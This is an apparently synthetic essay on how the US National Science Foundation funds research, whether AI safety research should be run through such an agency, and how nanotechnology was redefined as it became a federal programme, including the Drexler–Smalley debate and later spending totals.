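# Public Funding of Emerging Technologies, and Whether AI Safety Research Should Run Through a National Science Agency

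## How a science agency funds and shapes research

Governments pay for much of the research that companies have little reason to fund. Science agencies are one of the main channels for this money. These public bodies support outside scientists, mostly at universities, and choose projects largely through expert review. The United States set up one such agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), in 1950. The NSF covers nearly all of science and engineering, including computing, while other US agencies concentrate on health, energy or defence.

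Since 2022, people worried about the dangers of artificial intelligence have argued over whether a government that wants more AI safety research should have a science agency direct it. Supporters expect steady money and a way to reach professors and students who would otherwise work on something else. Critics reply that whoever pays for a field also gets to define it. They point to nanotechnology, a name that the engineer Eric Drexler had popularised for something much more specific before a federal programme begun in 2000 applied it to a great deal of chemistry and materials science. Whether that history supports the critics, and whether it applies to AI, depends partly on how grants work.

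AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Its central areas include alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. People disagree about what else belongs. A method that stops a self-driving car from misreading a scratched road sign prevents serious harm, but many who use the term have in mind far more capable systems that might escape human control. Others think that emphasis neglects harms already under way, such as discrimination by hiring software. Some safety work also serves commercial purposes. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers developed partly as alignment research and became a standard way to make products more useful.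 NSF's *Expanding the Frontiers of AI*, an undated fact sheet, lists safety with fairness, ethics, transparency and security. This broad wording suits an agency that serves the whole of computing, but it leaves unclear what "more AI safety research" would mean.

### One grant, from Congress to the final report

A computer scientist might seek NSF funding to detect deceptive answers by taking measurements inside a language model. Congress funds the NSF each year through six accounts, the largest of which is for research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The president proposes a budget, but Congress need not follow it. For fiscal 2026, the White House asked for about $3.9 billion and Congress enacted $8.75 billion, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Because the accounts are broad, the agency's leaders decide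 how to divide most of the money between subjects, unless Congress writes a particular programme into law.

The amount of funding obviously matters at this stage, but so does the category's name, because staff have to decide which spending counts under it. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives a total of $635.65 million for AI in fiscal 2024. Of that, $342.18 million came from the computing directorate and the rest from engineering, mathematics, biology, education and other parts of the agency. According to a footnote, the total may overlap with other topics. In the 2025 plan, the AI total was $965.18 million, more than the computing directorate's entire budget of $932.72 million. The increase may come partly from new work and partly from counting more kinds of spending as AI.

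NSF staff then publish a solicitation, which describes what research a programme will fund, who may apply and how reviewers will judge proposals. They shape research by setting the solicitation's scope. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026), which uses the agency's current term for solicitations, lists 12 worth over $1.5 billion in total. One covers biology at every level from the molecule to the biome, while another is limited to computing that exploits the dynamics of waves. Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF director, promised in September that when the agency gives direction it will "specify the objective, never the method" (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). That leaves researchers in a settled discipline a lot of freedom, but in a young field the objective may be most of what they disagree about.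 A call for "reliable AI", for example, would draw different people from a call for tests that expose hidden goals.

Political appointees now also influence the wording of funding calls. An August 2025 executive order told each agency head to name a senior appointee to set up a review of whether new calls and grants fit agency priorities and the national interest, according to *New Executive Order Calls for Reforming Federal Grant Oversight* (2025).

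Our computer scientist writes a proposal. NSF's *Merit Review Process* allows applicants to suggest reviewers and to name people who should not review their proposal. A programme officer, the NSF employee who runs the competition, checks the proposal first. Under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), staff return a proposal without sending it to reviewers if it does not respond to the call. Applicants therefore have good reason to describe their work in the call's vocabulary, whatever they plan to do.

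The proposal then goes to merit review, where outside experts judge it individually, as a panel, or both. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* defines the two criteria they apply. Intellectual merit is the project's potential to advance knowledge, within its own field or across fields. Broader impacts are its potential to benefit society and contribute to specific, desired outcomes. The NSF asks reviewers to consider five elements under each criterion, and a solicitation may add further criteria. A safety programme could, for instance, require applicants to explain how their results would still hold for more capable systems. Without such a requirement, reviewers would judge a proposal to improve medical image software and a proposal to study deceptive models by the same general criteria, and the benefit to society may be easier to show for the medical one.

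A proposal's chances depend heavily on who reviews it. NSF guidelines ask for some reviewers with special knowledge of the subfields involved and others with a more general view. For the deception project, a programme officer might pick machine-learning specialists, experts in software verification or people who already work on alignment. The machine-learning specialists might find the methods unremarkable, while the alignment researchers might find the question urgent. A new field has few established experts, and conflict-of-interest rules exclude any who are applicants. Since December 2025 a full proposal has needed only two reviewers, one of whom may be on the NSF's staff. Researchers have gathered a good deal of data on how reliably panels pick the better projects. Stone plans to experiment with "Golden Tickets", which would let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that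 a panel might not agree on.

Reviewers only advise the programme officer, who weighs their opinions and recommends an award or a rejection to a division director. The agency aims to tell applicants the outcome within six months. In making a recommendation, the officer may look beyond scores to the balance of the whole set of projects, and may favour a risky idea or the building of capacity "in a new and promising research area". This discretion lets a programme officer help a small field or pass it by. The 2025 executive order adds pressure from above, since it warns senior appointees not to "routinely defer" to peer reviewers, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *New Executive Order Reshapes Federal Grantmaking*.

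Once a proposal wins, NSF staff check the budget and the university's ability to manage federal money. The award then runs for three years on average, during which the researcher has wide freedom over methods. Stone wants to let more researchers ask for five years or longer, which would further weaken the agency's control over each project. Funding has also become less secure. President Trump (2025), in *EO 14332-Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, required discretionary grants to carry a clause that lets the government end them for its own convenience. People outside the NSF have already helped end awards. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes federal records in which DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, initiated terminations and the White House flagged awards to cut.

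Researchers report to the agency each year and again when the grant ends. The agency's last way to shape research is by deciding what counts as success, and so far this has been a weak one. In a report to Congress on one computer-science education programme, NSF staff rated 16 of 17 projects as making satisfactory progress; the other was missing an annual report. Staff mostly checked whether the work matched the plan in the proposal. An AI safety programme could pass such a test without making any AI system safer. The agency is designing a broader way to measure outcomes and intends to try it on a few programmes in fiscal 2027, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*.

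These rules may change soon. In July 2026, the agency proposed a sweeping rewrite of its grant manual, much of it to match regulations proposed by the White House budget office (Cobb 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). By November, the agency had dropped its plan to align its grantmaking with those proposed regulations, at least for now (van Deelen 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*).

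### Other routes for the money

Congress, appointees, staff and volunteer reviewers share authority at the NSF, and a researcher waits about half a year for a decision on a proposal. Other funders concentrate authority in fewer people.

A programme-manager agency gives one person most of the choice over what to fund. At DARPA, the US defence research agency, a technical expert typically joins for a few years, wins the director's approval for a goal, picks teams and can stop projects that fall behind. Money can reach teams within months. The manager answers to the director, and the agency answers through the Pentagon to Congress. In Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024), Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA head who was then the White House science adviser, gave the example of ARPA-H, a health agency on the same model. ARPA-H was putting together a programme in which the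 US drug regulator might accept AI models as a way into faster approval, and that prospect persuaded drug companies to offer data they normally keep to themselves. The manager of such a programme must be able to tell when a team has hit its target. Some parts of AI safety have targets like this, such as finding a flaw that someone has planted in a model, but researchers have no agreed test for the larger aim of showing that a system's goals match its makers' intentions. The NSF is borrowing from this model, with payments tied to milestones and with "X-Labs", temporary organisations that pursue a defined objective.

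A specialist government institute employs its own experts, who can do research, test commercial systems and award grants to outsiders. The leading example is Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff choose priorities under ministers, who answer to Parliament, and they can act quickly because they don't have to explain the field to a general science agency. They may also have access to company models that a university reviewer cannot see. The drawback is that the work depends on a small group and on the current minister, who can change the institute's purpose faster than anyone could redirect a whole discipline.

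Private philanthropy is the least constrained source of research funding. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Foundation staff can approve a small grant in weeks, fund a person without a university post and ignore a discipline's conventions. They answer to their board and donors, within tax and charity law, and don't have to explain rejections to applicants. That freedom let donors fund alignment research when few academics took it seriously. It also let a few people decide which versions of the problem got money, so private funders can set a field's agenda as firmly as public ones.

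### What $20 million buys

A hypothetical $20 million NSF programme, the size of the agency's first venture into AI safety in 2023, would pay for 34 projects if every award were of average size. In the agency's 2025 plan, the average research grant was $192,400 a year for 3.0 years, or $577,200 in total. The number of projects depends heavily on award size. *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*, a general NSF computing call, describes typical projects of $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three to four years. In an archived computing call, the NSF planned to divide $20 million among about four awards, and in one posted in August 2026, the NSF (2026) set a minimum of $15 million per award.

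| Kind of award | Cost of one award | Awards from $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Typical computing project, low end | $450,000 | 44 |
| Average NSF research grant | $577,200 | 34 |
| Typical computing project, high end | $1 million | 20 |
| Large award, archived computing call | about $5 million | 4 |
| Large award, August 2026 computing call | at least $15 million | 1 |

With 34 awards, many professors try the subject and some of them drift away afterwards. With one, a single team sets the tone.

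Suppose half the money supports doctoral students, and each costs a grant $90,000 a year in stipend, tuition and overheads. Ten million dollars then covers 111 student-years, or 37 students for three years. A US doctorate often takes five years or more, so the same sum would fund about 22 students from start to finish. At the 2025 plan's success rate of 18 per cent, 34 awards also imply about 190 proposals, most of which would receive no funding, and at least 380 reviews.

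The programme is tiny compared with the agency as a whole. Its $20 million equals 0.23 per cent of the 2026 appropriation, if the NSF commits it all in one year, and about 2 per cent of the 2025 AI total. It has 37 students, while NSF money supports roughly 40,200 graduate students. It would be a larger share of computing funding, at 7 per cent of the Future CoRe call's $280 million budget, according to NJIT's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*. The sums also limit what research grantees can do. In 2024 Prabhakar said the computing power behind the leading models cost in the billion-dollar range. Professors on average grants cannot train such systems, so they will tend to work on theory, use smaller models or rely on whatever access companies allow.

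### Judging what a programme changed

A small programme can still matter if it changes what people work on. Agenda-setting is a funder's influence over which questions researchers pursue, through definitions, budgets, reviewers and criteria. For example, a vision researcher might read a call on deceptive models and spend the next three years studying such models. Relabelling is describing existing work in a programme's terms to qualify for its money, with little change in the work. The same researcher might add "safety" to the title of a half-finished project on blurred photographs. An observer who counts titles would record both as growth in AI safety research.

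Dilution is the loss of a field's original focus as loosely related work enters under its name. If most "AI safety" papers were about recognizing blurred photographs, a student would have trouble finding research on unintended goals. This can result from relabelling, or from an agency sincerely regarding image reliability as safety and funding it well. A broader use of the name doesn't always harm the original work, which may grow even as its share of the field shrinks.

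Judging the programme's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. If 20 of the 34 projects would have won ordinary computing grants anyway, the programme added 14 safety projects, and the money it freed funded 20 other computing projects. The effect also depends on where the $20 million comes from. Other researchers lose no funding if Congress or a donor adds it to the existing budget, but if the agency takes it from its computing programmes, those programmes can fund about 34 fewer average-sized grants.

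## How nanotechnology was defined as it became a federal programme, 1986–2006

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Bill Clinton announced in January 2000, funded research that chemists, physicists and materials scientists were already doing on very small structures. Drexler had used the word "nanotechnology" since the mid-1980s for a way of manufacturing that nobody had yet put into practice. Whether the Initiative derailed his field depends on what he was proposing and what support it had before the government became involved.

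### Two technologies with one name

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small molecule. Chemists ordinarily mix reagents in a flask, where heat knocks the molecules together at random, and those that meet in the right position with enough energy react. In a 1981 paper, Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that tiny machines could position the molecules instead. An arm would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen point on a workpiece and hold it there until it bonded, a process he later called mechanosynthesis. Heat would make the arm tremble, but Drexler reasoned that the trembling is small compared with the distance between atoms, so the arm could still place the molecule accurately (1981 paper, quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

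Drexler worked out some of these steps on paper. To add carbon to a workpiece, for example, a tool brings a small, highly reactive carbon molecule to the surface, where it inserts into a strained double bond. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond between the tool and the carbon, and pulls away to break the rest.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, imagined "assemblers", machines no bigger than a protein that could build almost any object, including copies of themselves. It also warned that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth. *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, described something more like a desktop factory. Conveyors would bring in molecular parts, the smallest arms would join them into larger parts, and larger arms would join those, until a visible product came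 out. Drexler expected enormous output because small machines can work fast. An arm a millionth of a metre long, moving at the same speed as a metre-long arm, crosses its own length in a millionth of the time, so it can repeat its task a million times as often.

In the other kind of nanotechnology, manufacturers make materials in bulk by choosing the right ingredients and conditions, without mechanical arms. Materials start to behave differently below about 100 nanometres, partly because so many of their atoms lie at a surface and partly because quantum effects become important. A semiconductor crystal a few nanometres across gives off light whose colour depends on the crystal's size, and biologists use such crystals as tags. Mixing two per cent of clay nanoparticles into a common nylon raises the temperature at which it deforms from 60°C to 150°C, according to the White House's *Synthesis,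 Assembly, and Processing of Nanostructures*, a chapter of a 1999 report by the government's planners. Glassmakers in the fourth century used nanoparticles without knowing it when they coloured a cup with tiny particles of gold and silver.

In 1990 Donald Eigler, a physicist at IBM, and a colleague reported using the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". Drexler's supporters could see this as a crude first step towards an assembler, although the atoms sat loosely on very cold metal and the researchers had formed no strong chemical bonds between them.

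From the start, others used the word "nanotechnology" differently from Drexler. A Japanese engineer had used it in 1974 for very precise machining. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) described three uses of the word at the time: the head of a national laboratory at Cornell meant making ever smaller devices with chip-making techniques, an MIT chemist meant the synthesis of complex organic molecules, and Drexler meant self-replicating robots. After the broader uses had become dominant, Drexler renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing".

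### How the programme came together

In June 1992, before the Initiative's founders had spoken to Congress, Drexler told a Senate hearing led by Al Gore that building things molecule by molecule could become cleaner and more efficient than any existing form of manufacturing. Gore was enthusiastic. The historian McCray calls the hearing a "minor blip" in *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005), though it was the most visible discussion of nanotechnology in Congress up to then.

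Mihail Roco, a Romanian-born mechanical engineer who joined the NSF in 1990, turned nanotechnology into a federal programme. That year he won an internal competition for a programme on making nanoparticles quickly, and the NSF gave it about $3 million in 1991. In November 1996 he gathered a few researchers from Hewlett-Packard, the University of California, Berkeley and the Naval Research Laboratory to work out a vision for the field. They had little expectation of new money, he recalls in *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Roco, 2007). They then surveyed research around the world. At a workshop in May 1997, participants put federal spending at $115 million a year, more than half of it from the NSF, and stressed that Japan and Europe had organised programmes and the United States had none. A formal working group of federal agencies began in September 1998, according to Roco's (2004) timeline.

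On March 11, 1999, Roco had ten minutes to present the idea to White House officials, and he asked for half a billion dollars for fiscal 2001. Two other topics were on the agenda and more than two dozen were competing for priority elsewhere, but the discussion of nanotechnology ran for about two hours. Roco thought few experts gave the proposal even a small chance.

McCray describes Roco as determined to rid the field of exaggerated claims, yet bold promises helped win support for it. In April 1998 Neal Lane, who became Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a 60-atom carbon molecule, was the main witness at a House hearing in June 1999. He spoke of medical breakthroughs, drawing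 on his own experience of cancer. He also pointed out that this was "intrinsically small science", so the money would go to individual researchers all over the country rather than to one giant machine in one state.

The White House budget office recommended nanotechnology as the only new research topic for 2001, and Clinton announced the Initiative at the California Institute of Technology. Members of Congress mostly worried about management. Senator Christopher Bond, who chaired the panel that controlled the NSF's budget, doubted that the agency could handle so much money so quickly. By the autumn Congress had approved about $465 million across several agencies, 72 per cent more than the year before.

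The founders needed a definition that all those agencies could use. In the version Roco gives for the NSF and the Initiative, nanotechnology is the ability to understand, control and manipulate matter at the level of atoms, molecules and clusters of molecules, from about 0.1 to 100 nanometres, to create materials, devices and systems whose small structure gives them fundamentally new properties. Because everything has some structure at that scale, work counts as nanotechnology only if someone can measure or change the structure and gains a new property from doing so.

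A working molecular factory of the kind Drexler described would meet every condition in this definition, but so would stronger nylon. The 1999 planning chapter covered branching polymers, nanocrystals, carbon tubes, aerogels, industrial catalysts and low-cost ways of stamping patterns on surfaces. It even included light-emitting devices made of organic materials, which it described as "not strictly speaking a nanotechnology". The chapter also called for better ways to manipulate objects in three dimensions and predicted "nanomechanical machinery" eventually. Roco's twenty-year plan began with passive structures and reached active molecular systems after 2015. Machines broadly like Drexler's were therefore part of the official long-term vision, but Roco's plan for the first five years concentrated on fundamental research useful to many applications.

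Roco explains the definition's breadth as a way of keeping allies together. He writes that building the programme from the bottom up "solidified the community of scientists" behind moving funds into the area, whereas a top-down effort might have led to infighting. A narrower definition based on mechanosynthesis would have excluded most of the researchers whose support he needed.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

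Smalley credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology. In 1997 he gave the keynote talk at a conference of the Foresight Institute, the non-profit Drexler had co-founded to promote the technology and prepare society for it. He already had objections, and the interview in Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* contains most of the argument that he and Drexler would have in public six years later.

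In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, written for *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley described a problem he called "fat fingers". When a robot arm adds an atom to a structure, whether the atom bonds as intended depends on the 10 or 20 atoms around it. Each of these can move in three directions, so with 20 atoms the robot has 60 separate movements to control. Smalley reasoned that the robot would need an arm for every atom involved, but the arms could not all fit in the reaction space because they are also made of atoms and the space is only about one nanometre on each side.

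The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom a robot has picked up may stay attached to the robot, because atoms form bonds with whatever is near them. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical robots of this size "are simply not possible in our world".

Drexler's allies at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing posted a reply that year (Foresight Institute, *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*). In 2003, Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December, with three further letters and an introduction by its editor, Baum, in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

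Drexler answered that his machines would position whole reactive molecules, and that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms inside a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing has to hold them individually, and two molecules that meet in the right position react without further control. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, already build complex molecules without fingers.

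Smalley took this as conceding his point about fingers and turned to the comparison with enzymes. He asked where an assembler that works like an enzyme would get its enzymes, and how it would replace damaged ones. He argued that enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything unstable in water, and that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler meant to do equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley said, he was relying on a branch of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

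In his second letter Drexler said that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes or roaming robots. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without living cells, sometimes by reacting hot gases on a surface. Mechanical positioning would add control over where each reaction happened and prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules that never meet cannot react. For well-chosen reactions, he calculated, a machine could perform more than a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches between ones and zeros. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would change the molecules, their positions or the target.

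Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. The atoms must follow a particular path through many possible arrangements, he argued, and guiding them takes something very like an enzyme, which needs a liquid to work in. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably for Drexler was anything but "a very, very short list".

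The water argument was the weakest part of Smalley's case. In 1997 he told Pescovitz that with a catalyst or enzyme at the end of the robot's finger, "I think you can do it". By 2003 he insisted that this arrangement must also be in a liquid. The manufacture of silicon and diamond shows that useful chemistry can happen without a liquid, although it does not show that a machine could control that chemistry atom by atom. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

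The "short list" objection was much better. Drexler had calculations for why suitable reactions should exist, but a factory would need a whole set that worked with almost no errors, and he could point to few experiments. By 2000, a group led by Saw-Wai Hla had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and others had removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. Only laboratory work could show how long the list could become, so neither man could settle the question by letter.

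Readers did not settle the debate either. In the Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, Ralph Merkle, a close ally of Drexler's, counted five of eight letters the magazine printed in January 2004 as for molecular manufacturing, one as against and two as sceptical. Eight letters chosen by an editor are weak evidence of what chemists thought, but they suggest that Smalley did not speak for all of them.

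### How the feasibility study changed its subject

In both letters, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. Congress had nearly ordered one in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed two days after the magazine exchange appeared. The Act authorised $3.7 billion over four years and required outside reviews of the Initiative. An earlier version of the bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law called instead for a study of "the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices at the molecular scale.

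In self-assembly, parts move randomly in a liquid and stick where their shapes and electrical charges match. A chemist can design the parts and control the temperature but does not steer each part, so the design of the parts has to determine the finished structure. In molecular manufacturing, a computer would direct each part to its place, and a new program could produce a different object from the same parts.

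Asking whether self-assembly is feasible made little sense, because living cells and chemists do it all the time. In Rawstern's *Self-Assembly*, a newsletter issue with interviews on the change in wording, the nanotechnology analyst Paul Holister compares the question to a study of whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. In one interview, Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology says that the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, lobbied the legislators drafting the compromise bill. He credits the journalist Howard Lovy with discovering this, and says that Congress cut several other proposed technical studies. Phoenix campaigned for attention to molecular manufacturing, so he describes the lobbyists' purpose as an opponent, but nobody disputes that the wording changed.

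The change mattered less than Drexler's supporters feared. Christine Peterson, who had founded Foresight with Drexler, said in another newsletter interview that the people setting up the study were puzzled by their instructions and were looking through the bill's history to see what Congress had meant. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, held a workshop in February 2005 and published its answer in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Its committee took only a few paragraphs to answer the literal question, concluding that self-assembly was certainly feasible for materials and also feasible for devices, since manufacturers already used it for simple medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider the question that Congress had removed, whether people could build systems that manufacture complex things with molecular precision.

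The committee began with the limits of self-assembly. Simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, and the risk of a mistake grows with the number of parts. If each join has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, an object with a million joins comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million joins about once in 22,000 attempts. Very complicated objects therefore need some way to sort, check or guide their parts.

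Experiments gave some grounds for optimism. Australian researchers had used the hydrogen-plucking method to place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at the scale of atoms, though it noted a "vast gulf" between these slow experiments and a factory. If chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. The committee also did not think biological machinery needed the conditions of a living cell to work. It pointed out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment, which further weakens Smalley's argument about water.

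The committee reached no verdict on Drexler's factories. The theoretical arguments for them used accepted science, but researchers had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Modelling a structure on a computer can show that it would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems might reach, and the best research paths towards them, "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rocket travel, a work of visionary engineering written long before anyone could build the rockets it described.

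The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations that connected with the theoretical models and guided the long-term vision. It also suggested identifying useful research that biochemists were not already pursuing, choosing a few basic experiments critical to the long-term goals, and outlining "proof-of-principle" studies worth doing for their own sake. This fell well short of the coordinated engineering programme Drexler wanted, but it contradicted Smalley's "never" and gave the agencies a reasonable way to start.

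### Why the programme left molecular manufacturing out

The self-interest of established scientists explains some of what happened. Smalley campaigned for the Initiative while directing a $33 million nanoscale research centre at Rice, and the 1999 planning chapter included several paragraphs on the carbon tubes he worked on. Roco's coalition gave researchers in many disciplines a reason to support a broad programme, but not to reserve part of it for Drexler. These scientists already had public money for their own work, though, and did not take grants away from molecular manufacturing. Smith (1998), in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, put worldwide spending at over $1 billion a year before the Initiative existed, and said that most of the research came from scientists working on small questions within their own disciplines.

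The programme's promoters may have drawn on the excitement Drexler had created. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision when they voted for the programme. McCray makes the milder claim that science managers repackaged the grand promises of Drexler and others for Congress. McCray's claim fits the evidence better. In his announcement, Clinton spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, a library's worth of data in a device the size of a sugar cube, and the detection of tumours only a few cells across, none of which requires Drexler's assemblers.

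Scientists also had sincere technical doubts early on. MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* appeared in March 1999, the month of Roco's pitch. In it, Mark Reed, the head of electrical engineering at Yale, said that no experiment had verified any of Drexler's ideas. Eigler called them "nanofanciful notions" and said that Drexler had had no influence on the science. Drexler would have struggled to win a grant because views like these were common among the people who would review proposals.

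However, Eigler said he was judging from "what little I've seen", and his criticism was a magazine quotation, not a review of *Nanosystems*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as research. Mody (2004) observes in *Small, but Determined* that most disciplines work with the materials and instruments they have now, whereas Drexler designed machines for tools that did not yet exist. Reviewers at a science agency ask what an applicant can test during a three-year grant, which helps to explain why Drexler's programme received no money from the Initiative. It does not explain the change to the 2003 Act, because a feasibility study was the obvious way for Congress to test any suspicion that molecular manufacturing was technically weak.

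Fear of public alarm explains that change better than it explains the original design. Roco's group had already settled its definition, and Clinton had already announced the Initiative, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a warning in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy wrote that self-replicating machines might spread out of control and destroy the natural world, the "grey goo" scenario. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy affected the debate in Congress that summer. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* followed in 2002.

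The fear did affect how the Initiative's supporters talked about Drexler. In a government report on the social implications of nanotechnology, Smalley called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy", according to the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. He urged people not to let a "nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology. Roco lists grey goo among the waves of scepticism the programme had to overcome. The Foresight Institute has claimed that Smalley dismissed assemblers because he feared for government funding. That cannot have been his only reason, since he raised the objection about fat and sticky fingers in 1997, three years before Joy's article. But his tone did change. In 1997 he described Drexler's followers as a fan club and said, laughing, "God love 'em". In his last letter of 2003 he described schoolchildren near Houston who were deeply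 worried about nanobots, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

Technical doubts and the politics of a broad coalition are enough to explain why the 2000 programme had no section on molecular manufacturing. The change to the study looks more like an effort to keep an awkward subject out of an official document. It is less clear whether the trade group mainly feared public alarm, embarrassment or a distraction from its members' products, because the surviving accounts of its lobbying come from its opponents.

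### What Drexler's programme lost

Even without the Initiative, a programme to build assemblers would most likely have received almost no federal money, so the Initiative can hardly be said to have derailed molecular manufacturing. In 1998 the United States had no formal nanotechnology policy, by Smith's account, and Drexler worked mainly through small non-profit organisations. His ideas had won admirers in Silicon Valley and a hearing before a future vice-president, but no federal programme. They had also attracted scorn for years, including a critic's jibe about "nanoreligion" in *Science* in 1991.

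Related research might well have had less money too. Drexler wrote in 2003 that current efforts in protein engineering, organic synthesis, computational chemistry and the manipulation of atoms all "constitute progress toward molecular manufacturing". He expected the first steps to use self-assembly, with molecules designed to join up into simple machines that could help build better ones. The Initiative supported several of these areas, but Drexler complained that nobody was fitting the pieces together. He saw molecular manufacturing as an engineering goal that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" would never reach. A science agency is set up to make many separate grants, so a programme-manager agency might have suited him better, if a manager there had believed in the goal.

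A more demanding comparison is with an Initiative that had set aside a little money for Drexler's ideas. One per cent of the first year's budget would have been $4.65 million, more than the NSF spent on nanoparticles when Roco's first programme began. That could have paid several teams to test proposed reactions and find out how short Smalley's list was, though it would not have built a factory. Roco's coalition could probably have survived this spending. By this comparison, molecular manufacturing lost several years of cheap experiments.

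It may also have lost people, although this is harder to show. In 1997 Smalley thought the mood was changing. He said chemists had seen the field as a "lunatic fringe", but graduate students and younger professors were beginning to ask whether they could build the things its enthusiasts described. In 2003 Smalley, the country's best-known nanotechnologist, was asking chemists to join him in telling children that such machines would never exist. This may have deterred young chemists who needed grants and permanent jobs.

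Several public agencies eventually funded work of this kind. In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, to try reactions that Freitas and Merkle had proposed for building diamond. By 2011 Moriarty's group could flip pairs of silicon atoms between two positions with mechanical force alone, which showed mechanical control of a chemical bond, but the group did not go on to build diamond. In Australia, Michelle Simmons's group used the hydrogen-plucking method to make a transistor from a single phosphorus atom in 2012. In 2022 the Texas company Zyvex Labs, with support from DARPA and the US Department of Energy, began selling a machine that draws patterns less than a nanometre wide on silicon. These tools are precise but slow, and they are still very far from a desktop factory. They work on flat surfaces,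 mostly with one kind of material, and are useful chiefly for research on quantum computers.

Protein design has advanced further. In the 2004 newsletter, Drexler named David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, among the people whose molecules might form the first generation of machines. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and his laboratory got much of its public funding from agencies that support biology and medicine.

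## What the nanotechnology money did to research and expectations, 2001–2026

A grant to design new proteins can count as biology, nanotechnology or both, depending on how an agency's staff classify it. The same goes for grants on catalysts, computer chips and cancer drugs. The Initiative's published budget is the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology, so it can grow without any new research, as can the NSF's total for AI.

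### What the totals count

Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $464 million in 2001 to nearly $1.8 billion in 2010, according to Shapira and Wang's *Follow the money* (2010). It reached $2.25 billion in 2024. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) puts cumulative spending at nearly $47 billion, including the White House's request for 2026.

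About $5 billion of that appears to be pandemic money, without which the total would be about $42 billion. Some COVID-19 vaccines carry their genetic instructions into cells inside tiny fatty particles, and a federal health agency that financed vaccines reported its emergency spending as nanotechnology. In 2021 the agency supplied $1.71 billion of a reported $3.78 billion, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's supplement to the 2023 budget. Official graphs of annual spending leave out the emergency money, but the cumulative figure seems to include it. That figure rose from almost $29 billion in 2019, according to JD Supra, to $40.7 billion three budgets later, and ordinary spending accounts for little more than half of the increase.

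Smaller changes in counting also affect the record. NASA reported $12.6 million for 2021 and $80.1 million for 2024, but by then it had started counting previously unreported work in its science directorate. Agencies list just over $2.7 billion in nanotechnology awards to small businesses since 2004, although not all of the agencies mention nanotechnology in their calls for those awards.

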